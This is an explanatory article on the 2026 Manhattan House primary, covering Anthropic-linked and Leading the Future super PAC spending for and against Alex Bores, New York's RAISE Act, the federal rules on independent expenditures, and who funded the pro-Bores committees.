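# Anthropic-linked super PAC spending for Alex Bores in New York's 12th congressional district

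## The Manhattan primary and the rules on outside spending

On June 23, 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, chose their candidate for the US House of Representatives. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. Those known to have received money from the AI company Anthropic or its employees spent well over $10 million supporting Bores, though Anthropic says its own corporate donations could not go toward elections. A rival super PAC network, Leading the Future, spent about $8 million against him. Its main funders are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

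### The district and the candidates

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, including the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and Midtown. It has the highest per-capita income in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who had served in the House since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would not run again.

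Nadler took 80.6% of the vote in his last general election, in 2024, so the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat, as Lasher did in November. Only registered Democrats could vote in the primary, and about 108,000 did. New York has no runoff for these contests, so a candidate in a crowded field could win with well under half of a fairly small vote and then hold a safe seat, potentially for decades.

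Several candidates dropped out of a very crowded field well before June, leaving Bores, Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway as the main contenders. Lasher, a first-term assemblyman from the Upper West Side, had worked for both Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm* (Nichols, 2026) recounts that both men and many of the district's Democratic clubs endorsed him. Governor Kathy Hochul also backed him. Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of John F. Kennedy, argued that he could reach young voters whom the party was losing. Conway, a former Republican lawyer who became one of Donald Trump's best-known critics, promised to serve a single term and spend it on impeachment. Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, also ran but received less attention.

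Bores and Lasher differed little on policy. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a disagreement with Lasher, he couldn't. Much of the argument was therefore about personality, neighborhood loyalties and, as the spending grew, who was paying for the advertising.

### Alex Bores

Bores, who was 35 at the time of the primary, grew up on the Upper East Side. He studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell and later earned a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech. In 2014 he joined Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to government agencies and businesses, and eventually led some of its work for the US government. One of his projects helped the Department of Justice investigate pharmacies that overprescribed opioids.

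Bores left Palantir in 2019 because, he says, the company renewed its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which Bores disputed. Having worked at Palantir was awkward for a candidate in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is also one of the donors to Leading the Future, Newsday (2026) reported.

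After working at two smaller technology companies, Bores won the State Assembly seat for the 73rd district, on the Upper East Side, in November 2022. He entered the race for Congress in October 2025. The governor had not yet signed his AI bill when Leading the Future announced the next month that it would target him.

### The RAISE Act

That bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, regulates the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which the law calls "frontier" models. Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the State Senate, and both chambers passed it in June 2025. A poll that month found 84% of New Yorkers in favor, although poll results on a bill few people have heard of depend a lot on how the pollster describes it.

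Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the final Act puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which it identifies by a $500 million revenue threshold. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies the Act covers. So the Anthropic-linked groups were trying to elect the author of a law that applies to Anthropic.

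A covered company must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. Newsday describes the risks covered as those that could injure more than 50 people, and gives engineered viruses as an example. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, counted from when it identifies the incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, oversees these requirements. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

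The legislature's original version was tougher on several points. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, submit them to the authorities and review them every year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

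Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on that cut before she signed the bill, but the text she signed on December 19, 2025 was still the old one. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) noted in January that the statute still defined covered companies by how much they spent on computing, and that the revenue threshold and lower penalties were yet to come. Hochul signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier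 AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The whole law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company had yet had to comply with any of it when Manhattan voted.

Two further facts make it harder to read the primary as a vote on the RAISE Act. Newsday reported that Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version. The two front-runners, Bores and Lasher, also both supported the Act, and a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the largest spender for Bores, described Lasher as a cosponsor.

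The House seat mattered to state AI laws because its holder could vote on federal pre-emption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that it considered "onerous". His administration also wanted Congress to pass a national standard that would bar states from having their own AI rules, which would override the RAISE Act.

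### Why super PACs have no limits

Federal law lets an individual give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules. The primary and the general election count separately. Donated goods and services count toward the cap at their normal price, so a donor cannot get around it by paying the campaign's printer. Corporations may not give to federal candidates. Anthropic therefore could not legally have contributed to Bores's campaign, but its eligible employees could each have given up to $3,500 for the primary.

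Super PACs are exempt from these caps because of two court decisions from early 2010, whose reasoning starts from an older case, *Buckley v. Valeo*. In that case, the Supreme Court distinguished gifts to a candidate from money that someone spends independently to support one. The Court reasoned that a gift could be part of a corrupt exchange. Spending without the candidate's involvement carried less of that risk, so the government had less reason to limit it.

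In January 2010 the Supreme Court extended the protection for independent spending to corporations. According to the FEC's summary of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Court found that independent spending, including by corporations, does not "give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". Congress therefore could not ban it. The Court left the ban on corporate contributions to candidates in place.

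Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the $5,000 limit on what each donor could give SpeechNow per year. The group wanted to pool money from individuals and spend it only on independent advertising. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, then giving money to a group that does nothing else cannot corrupt either. Together with *Citizens United*, which had already allowed corporations to spend independently, the ruling led to today's super PACs, which can take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions.

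A lower court had reached the opposite conclusion in the same case, for a reason relevant to this race. According to the FEC's summary, it feared that without limits wealthy donors could hide behind groups with "dubious and misleading names". The appeals court struck down the limits but upheld the duty to register and report, because it thought voters had good reason to want to know who was behind a message about a candidate and who had paid for it.

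### What counts as independent

Spending can be unlimited only if it is independent, and the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* sets two conditions for that. The expenditure must pay for a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, either through a phrase like "Smith for Congress" or because no reasonable person could read it any other way, regardless of what its author intended. The spender also must not make it in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at their request or suggestion. Foreign nationals and federal government contractors may not make independent expenditures.

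Spending that breaks the second condition is coordinated. The law then treats it as a gift to the candidate and the usual limits apply, which for a million-dollar ad campaign means it is illegal. The FEC uses a three-part test, and a communication has to meet all three parts to count as coordinated:

- Someone other than the campaign or party paid for it.
- The content is electoral. An ad that names a House candidate and runs in the district within 90 days of the election is enough.
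- The spender and the campaign interacted in one of several listed ways.

A super PAC ad in the last weeks of a primary will nearly always meet the payment and content parts of the federal coordination test, so arguments are about the third part, conduct. An ad can meet that part without a formal agreement if the campaign asked for it, agreed when the super PAC suggested it, helped decide its content, audience or timing, or told the super PAC about the campaign's plans in a substantial discussion. It can also do so if a consultant or former staffer who worked for the campaign within the previous 120 days passed on useful inside information.

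Under most of these standards, information from a public source does not count, and the FEC lists a candidate's own website as a public source. A consulting firm can also work for both the campaign and the super PAC if it keeps the two teams apart under a written firewall policy. A super PAC can therefore know a good deal about what a campaign wants it to do and still be legally independent.

### What the public gets to see

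Until the 20th day before an election, a committee whose independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000 must report them to the FEC within 48 hours of the ad reaching the public, and must file again each time it spends another $10,000. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. For the June 23 primary, the change came after June 3. Each 24- or 48-hour report lists the company the committee paid, the amount, the date, the purpose (such as television or mail) and the candidate supported or opposed. The person who signs certifies under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*.

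These quick reports do not list the super PAC's donors. The committee's regular monthly or quarterly reports do, and they must itemize everyone who gives more than $200. They also list each individual donor's employer, which is how reporters can tell that a particular donor works at Anthropic. A super PAC that files monthly has until July 20 to report its June donations, four weeks after this primary.

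Political money is harder to trace when it passes through a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named for the section of the tax code that covers it. These nonprofits may campaign for candidates as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. It is unclear how to measure this, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that critics have faulted the tax authorities for not issuing guidance. The nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Since 2020 they have not had to name them to the Internal Revenue Service either, though they must keep a record of the names. PBS's *The rules that govern 501(c)(4)s* traces the secrecy to a 1958 Supreme Court decision that let the NAACP, a civil rights organization, keep its membership private because exposure could lead to harassment. When the money pays for election spending, it is known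 as "dark money," and both parties use it.

If such a nonprofit buys election ads itself, it has to report the spending to the FEC and may have to name some donors. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) describes a case over the Republican-aligned group Crossroads GPS, part of the long litigation over which donors must be named. But the nonprofit can instead give money to a super PAC.

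An invented example shows the difference. Dana Reed, a rich engineer, wants to put $1 million behind a House candidate. Suppose she gives it straight to a super PAC, which spends it all on television. Within a day or two, a filing shows that the super PAC paid a media firm $1 million for ads supporting the candidate. Some weeks later, the regular report lists Dana Reed, her employer, the date and the amount. Anyone can put the two filings together. (A viewer who sees only the ad learns the super PAC's name and nothing about Reed.)

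Now suppose Reed gives the $1 million to a 501(c)(4) for its general work, and the nonprofit later gives $1 million to the same super PAC. The first filing is the same, including the media firm, but the second lists the nonprofit as the donor. Reed's name stays in the nonprofit's own records and does not appear in the public filings.

Even if Reed announces her gift, an outsider cannot tell whether the nonprofit passed on her money or someone else's if it also holds $4 million from other people. She can also truthfully say that she forbade it to spend her share on elections. Something close to this happened in the Bores race. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million in corporate money to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), and says the money could not go toward federal elections. Most of the nonprofit's other donors are not public.

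### The committees

Brad Carson, a former Democratic member of Congress, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican member, lead Public First Action, the nonprofit that took Anthropic's corporate donations. Three super PACs operate alongside it: Public First, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democratic races; and Defending Our Values PAC, for Republican races. News reports often call any or all of these groups "Public First", which makes it hard to distinguish the nonprofit from the super PAC that bought the advertising for Bores. Some of the groups that backed Bores had no known money from Anthropic or its employees.

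| Committee | Side | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | The Public First network, whose nonprofit received Anthropic's corporate donations; Anthropic says these could not go toward elections |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | A separate super PAC whose largest early donor was an Anthropic employee |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and personal investor in Anthropic |
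| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | The American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and other groups |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Chiefly Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Think Big | Against Bores | Leading the Future, as its Democratic affiliate; it paid for the ads against Bores |

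## How each side explained the spending

Public First and Bores said the spending was meant to protect a legislator whom the industry had threatened. Leading the Future called Bores Anthropic's candidate. Bores's opponents said both networks were using technology money to try to gain a seat in Congress. Anthropic said it wasn't funding candidates.

### Public First, Bores and Larsen: a counterweight

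When Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, it presented the decision as retaliation for his work on the RAISE Act. It also promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians around the country who played "political games with the future of American leadership" on AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Bores built much of his campaign on the spending against him. A week before the vote, he published an essay in The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026). In it, he described getting a call about the super PAC's plans as he and his wife prepared to celebrate their wedding anniversary. The group first pledged "millions" and three weeks later said it would spend at least $10 million. He wrote that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.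 The statement that Politico quotes is similar in meaning but doesn't contain those words.

The essay argues that if attack ads kept Bores out of Congress, legislators everywhere would avoid AI, and if he won, they would see that a politician could survive the spending. Bores said Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject. The argument is about the legislators watching the race and doesn't depend on Lasher being worse on AI, so it still works even though he supported the same law.

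Brad Carson, the co-leader of Public First Action, made the same case for his network's money. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he said the goal was to reassure candidates that they needn't fear "the Death Star" coming after them just for engaging with AI policy. Public First had then pledged $50 million for the midterms, about half of what Leading the Future planned to spend, and Carson argued that public opinion would make up the difference. A smaller fund can reassure candidates without matching Leading the Future everywhere, as long as legislators believe that someone will pay for a reply when the ads start.

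Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire behind You Can Push Back, gave a similar reason. He said in a statement to Newsday that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Reports on Leading the Future usually name OpenAI's president among its donors, but not OpenAI itself. Larsen therefore blurred the distinction between a company and its people, which Anthropic asks everyone to respect in its own case.

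Carson objected when Newsday suggested that Public First was an Anthropic tool. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he said, adding that both had wealthy supporters. He later said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given to his group, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). If true, this is good evidence for his view, because someone who works at OpenAI has no commercial reason to help Anthropic. But Public First Action doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't verify his claim.

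Some observers with no stake in either network also thought the spending was mainly a message to other politicians. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation. She expected whichever side won to use the victory as a threat to other candidates. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a similar view from Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. He thought Leading the Future was telling politicians that it would target them if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was telling them that they could count on its support.

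Kovacevich also thought Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. That aim is more ambitious than protecting a legislator from retaliation, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart because both lead to the same ads.

### Leading the Future: Anthropic's candidate

Leading the Future first objected to Bores's bill, the RAISE Act. In November 2025 its leaders called for "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework for AI" and said that bills like the RAISE Act would damage growth, competitiveness and national security, according to Newsio (2025). In its first ads, in December, the group said the Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In another early ad, it warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

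The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger than the slogan suggests. A company normally builds one model and releases it to the whole country. If many states regulate how it builds that model, it must either satisfy all of them or let the strictest state set the rule for everyone. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats the development of AI as a national matter and its use, for example by a school district, as a local one. The RAISE Act covers how developers manage the risks of their models, so someone could support many state AI laws and still think that Congress should have written this one.

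Leading the Future also invoked China, with spokesperson Jesse Hunt telling NOTUS that groups on the other side would "open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". Hunt did not explain how a New York reporting requirement would lead to Chinese dominance.

By the spring, Leading the Future was talking more about who supported Bores. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, did so most fully in a May Politico article, *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), where he attributed any support Bores had to direct financial investments by Anthropic, its investors and "the dark money groups it funds". He said they "were with him at the beginning of his campaign" and had paid for its launch. Anyone who thought backing Bores meant taking on billionaires, he said, should "do a quick Google search". Think Big, the affiliate that ran the ads, added that Bores had taken donations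 from people linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people warn that AI could threaten human existence.

The criticism was politically fair. Bores was campaigning against technology megadonors while other technology donors spent millions on his behalf, and voters could find that awkward without thinking him corrupt. The specific claims are weaker. Federal law barred Anthropic from funding the launch of his campaign, though its employees and investors could have contributed within the usual limits. Vlasto also said that people had anticipated the support for Bores "long before Leading the Future even existed". Leading the Future started in August 2025 and Bores entered the race in October, so this would require a plan to back his campaign well before it began. The article gives no evidence of such a plan.

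Alyssa Cass, a spokesperson for Bores, replied that Leading the Future was now claiming the teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates who supported him "were somehow tricked" into it. Vlasto's "any support" was too strong. The teachers' union behind Guardrails Alliance, for example, had its own reasons to want AI regulation.

### Accepting the law and opposing its author

By July, Vlasto's group had spent heavily to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. That month, Vlasto told CNBC that the group was not against state laws, and cited its support for the Act as proof.

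This is less contradictory than it looks because the bill changed so much. The version the legislature passed prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. That version also required detailed safety standards that reasonably reduced the risk. Governor Hochul's rewrite removed both and substituted text nearly identical to California's AI safety law, SB 53, people who had seen it told Axios.

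The ban on risky releases was probably the most important provision cut. A disclosure rule mostly takes up staff time, but the ban would have let New York penalize a company for launching a product. Since companies generally launch nationwide, New York's judgment would in practice have applied to the whole country. Once the ban was gone and the text resembled California's, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws was also much weaker.

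Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version of the RAISE Act, according to CNBC. This explanation is somewhat plausible because Bores would vote on future laws in Congress, and he had published a plan for them in February. The plan called for independent safety testing of powerful models, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). While drafting the RAISE Act, he had consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and had dropped a requirement for third-party safety audits that he says the industry refused to accept. His federal plan would have revived a similar requirement. A group that could accept the final Act but not the first draft had reason to prefer another candidate.

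But Lasher, the other candidate, had cosponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the primary that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Yet by early June, outside groups of all kinds had spent $129,000 against Lasher and more than $4.1 million against Bores, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026).

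Leading the Future was also willing to work with people who wanted regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that in May it endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needed regulation. Bores differed from them because he had led the effort to regulate AI and put his name on it. His policy views explain why Leading the Future disliked him, but not why it singled him out. A wish to deter other legislators does explain that, so on this point Bores's account of the group's motives fits the evidence better than the group's own account.

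### The rivals: technology money on both sides

Newsday reported that Jack Schlossberg told Bores at one debate, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and added that the conflict had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's megadonors. Bores's opponents had a clear reason to say this, since it turned his best argument against him.

Lasher raised the Anthropic-linked spending moments into a televised debate on June 4. He said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company spending millions to defeat him but leaving out Anthropic and a crypto billionaire, Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*. Lasher described Anthropic itself as the spender, which the company denies. He also brought up Bores's "A" rating from a pro-crypto group. Schlossberg said the important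 question was whether the regulators were "disinterested". After the debate, Lasher told reporters that Bores was perpetrating "a fraud on the voters", City & State reported.

The debate lines reflect an ordinary worry about conflicts of interest. A legislator who owes his seat to a company's employees and investors may find it harder to vote against that company, even if nobody asks him for anything. This worry applies whether or not Anthropic's policies are good. Federal courts set aside roughly the same worry in 2010.

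The worry also applies to Lasher. Michael Bloomberg, his former boss, put $10 million behind him, according to Rogelberg. Voters who heard Lasher warn about rich backers might reasonably have wanted to know about his own, though he could answer that Bloomberg doesn't run an AI company.

Bores first accused his opponents of spreading "Trump disinformation", which didn't answer them. His better argument was that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of them won. In a statement to Newsday, he called the race "one ideology versus another", not one company against another, and said teachers, tech workers and progressive activists were on his side. He had also begun to treat Leading the Future as an opponent. In May he challenged the super PAC to a debate and let it choose the moderator, according to Nguyen's Verge column, *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections*. The super PAC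 declined to comment.

On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Several outside critics shared his view of the two networks. White told Michigan Public that the networks' antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Nguyen thought companies were using super PACs to attack their rivals and that the candidate was in some ways incidental.

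Campaign Legal Center, which wants much stricter rules on election spending, goes furthest in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It treats OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors as a single interest, "Big AI", and compares them to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. It counts more than $180 million that they had given to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. Its objection, which would apply even if one of the companies were right, is that the public's concerns get less of a hearing when companies pay for most of the debate about their own regulation.

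The center lumps company money together with personal money and describes all of it as an effort to elect candidates, although Anthropic denies that its corporate gifts had that purpose. The center also says that the industry's spending drowns out public concerns about AI, such as lost jobs and threats to safety, but much of the money in this race supported a candidate who was campaigning on those concerns.

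### Would regulation help Anthropic's business?

Besides calling Bores compromised, Schlossberg said at the June 4 debate that Bores's proposed regulation was "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control. He didn't explain how, but a familiar argument is that established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps new competitors out. Companies have to pay for lawyers, testing and reports to comply, and a large company can spread those costs over more revenue than a small one can.

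Anthropic (2026) tried to answer this in the February post announcing its first donation to Public First Action. It said the policies it supported were not for its benefit as a developer, because "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied wanting to hold back smaller developers, and said transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

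This is a good answer for the RAISE Act, which spares small companies from its heaviest duties but does not spare Anthropic. Anthropic has since asked for tougher treatment, calling in July for independent evaluation of powerful models, civil penalties, and eventually a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Bores's own plan included a tax on large AI companies to fund an "AI dividend", so a company that cared only about its profits would have been an unlikely supporter.

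The answer is less complete for large competitors. OpenAI has to follow the same rules as Anthropic, so any commercial advantage depends on which company finds them easier to follow. Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful company, so it might lose less from rules that require all companies to be careful. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on AI chips, citing national security. That argument may well be right, but the controls would also benefit Anthropic by hindering its Chinese competitors.

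Anthropic's motive could have been partly commercial, and no statement from the company could rule that out, but there isn't much evidence that this was the main motive. A commercial motive is easier to suspect on the other side, where investors opposed strict rules on their own investments. Bores told NOTUS that Leading the Future's $100 million was an "insane amount" to spend on politics but "just a [venture capital] investment" for its backers, whose returns could be trillions.

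### Anthropic: public education, not candidates

Anthropic's position is that it was not involved, as a company, in the fight over Bores. In a February post, it said that its first $20 million donation would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. In July it gave another $20 million and said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election, which Axios (2026) also reported. It described the donations as a way to "raise the salience" of the policy debate.

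This position is coherent, since a company can want voters and lawmakers to hear more about AI risks without wanting to choose who represents the 12th district. Personal donations by its people are a separate matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to a pro-regulation super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

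The company was slow to make any of this clear. Its February post did not mention a restriction on election spending. In the post, Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. Many news outlets concluded that the money would pay for election ads. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic corrected them in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

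Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First. In its view, the apparent backing of a very rich company made the network look like a credible counterweight, might have attracted other donors, and made it politically safer for politicians to support stronger rules. If so, Anthropic's corporate gift could have affected elections without paying for any election ads, because Carson's strategy depended on what legislators believed about his resources.

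Education and electioneering can also look alike. Transformer cites a Public First Action ad that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so the tax authorities might not count it as political activity, but most viewers would probably have taken it for a campaign ad.

### What the two networks disagree about

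Both super PAC networks say they want federal AI rules, but they disagree about when those rules should override state laws and how strict state laws may be. Leading the Future told The New Republic that any claim that it opposed regulation was "flat wrong", although news coverage often described the race as a contest between supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

In February, Anthropic listed Public First Action's policy as "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington came up with a comprehensive approach. So his group accepts a single national standard in principle but objects to Congress replacing state laws with weaker rules or none.

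Leading the Future's main goal, according to Axios, is to elect people from both parties who support federal policy, and so prevent a state-by-state approach. Vlasto asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework", which leaves open how strict the rules should be.

If Congress passed a law that required companies to publish safety plans, set lower fines than New York's, and barred states from adding requirements, Public First Action would have to oppose it because the state laws it replaced were stronger. Leading the Future could support it without contradicting anything it has said.

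Leading the Future accepts the version of the RAISE Act that resembles California's law but fought the version that went further. Public First Action is more supportive of state AI laws in general and has campaigned against attempts to override them.

Bores's position on this was close to Public First Action's. When Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years, Gounardes and Bores (2025) warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. After California passed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) responded to the patchwork charge in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, saying that New York and California could create a "de facto national standard" while Congress did nothing.

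Bores's answer works only if the two laws are alike, and in September 2025 his bill was stricter than California's. According to Fox News, Julie Samuels of TechNYC, an industry group, used almost the same phrase to defend bringing the RAISE Act into line with California's standards. Bores had resisted that change, but it made his answer more convincing.

House majority leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". Those positions leave room for a deal in which states give up their laws in return for a federal one, and the networks were spending partly to influence how strict that federal law would be. The companies had moved closer together since November. Politico reported that by the time of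 the primary, OpenAI had begun to support tougher state measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

Much of the argument over this race depends on facts that people can check, although motives are hard to prove. Whether Bores was Anthropic's candidate depends on whether the company, its employees or donors who remain unnamed paid for the ads. Whether the money defended AI regulation or simply promoted a candidate depends on what it bought. Calling the pro-Bores spending a counterweight requires knowing how much each side spent, and when. Both networks also assume that the money had some effect on voters in the 12th district when they talk of sending a message to other politicians.

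## Who paid for the pro-Bores super PACs

Most of the money that super PACs spent to support Bores came from donors whose names are still not public. They gave to the nonprofit Public First Action, which sent the money on to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic employees also gave under their own names, but those gifts could have paid for at most about a quarter of the Anthropic-linked groups' spending for Bores. Anthropic itself gave the nonprofit $20 million before the primary and says none of it could go toward elections.

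### What Jobs and Democracy PAC received

Jobs and Democracy PAC raised $20.74 million through September 30, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles the committees' filings. The tracker counts $15.03 million in independent expenditures for Bores.

| Source of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, the nonprofit | $15.40 million | 74% |
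| Public First, the bipartisan super PAC | $4.05 million | 20% |
| Six named individuals | $0.24 million | 1% |
| Stronger Together PA, another committee | $0.01 million | under 1% |
| Remainder | $1.04 million | 5% |

A single receipt of $979,408, dated March 31, accounts for nearly all of the remainder. It came from Bryson Gillette, the consulting firm that places the PAC's ads. It is much more likely to be a refund than a donation, because a firm that is paid by campaigns has little reason to give a client a million dollars, but it can look like a donation in a list of contributors.

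The PAC's correspondence supports this but doesn't prove it. In August its treasurer told the FEC, in Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), that Bryson Gillette had fully refunded a digital ad buy and that the PAC had recorded the repayment as an offset to its spending. The letter gives no amount and concerns a report that starts on April 1, the day after the $979,408 receipt is dated, so the treasurer may have been describing a different refund. If the March receipt was also a refund, it was the PAC's own money coming back, not money from a new donor.

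Some of the $20.74 million arrived too late to pay for advertising before the vote. Public First Action gave the PAC $2.65 million in February and nearly $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The rest of the nonprofit's money, at least $2.7 million, must have arrived between July and September. That money could have helped Bores only by paying off bills from the primary, and the PAC still had about $1.3 million on hand on June 30. Essentially all the money from the Public First super PAC came before June 23.

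### Who gave to the Public First super PAC

The super PAC Public First has reported no independent expenditures. It collected money and passed it to the network's other two super PACs. From January to March, its two large donors were Public First Action, which gave $1 million, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. In the same months, it sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to the Republican affiliate, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

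Large gifts from Anthropic employees began in May. Most of the dates below come from Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for April through June. Jan Leike, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, appears twice because he had already given directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

| Anthropic employee | Amount | Date in 2026 | Committee |
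|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | $100,000 | February | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | $1,000,000 | May 4 | Public First |
| Peter Lofgren | $999,900 | June 8 | Public First |
| Jan Leike | $400,000 | June 8 | Public First |
| Nicholas Joseph | $250,000 | June 10 | Public First |
| Shauna Kravec | $500,000 | June 11 | Public First |
| Adam Jermyn | $5,000 | June 22 | Public First |

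The gifts add up to about $3.25 million. Leike also gave $100,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, and Lofgren gave it $5,000, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Those two gifts don't count toward Bores because they went to the network's Republican super PAC.

Public First had so few donors that its money can be traced quite closely. It held $445,842 at the start of April and received Amodei's $1 million on May 4. Public First then sent Jobs and Democracy PAC $750,000 on May 22, $150,000 on May 26 and $400,000 on June 3. These transfers total $1.3 million, so Public First needed most of Amodei's gift to make them.

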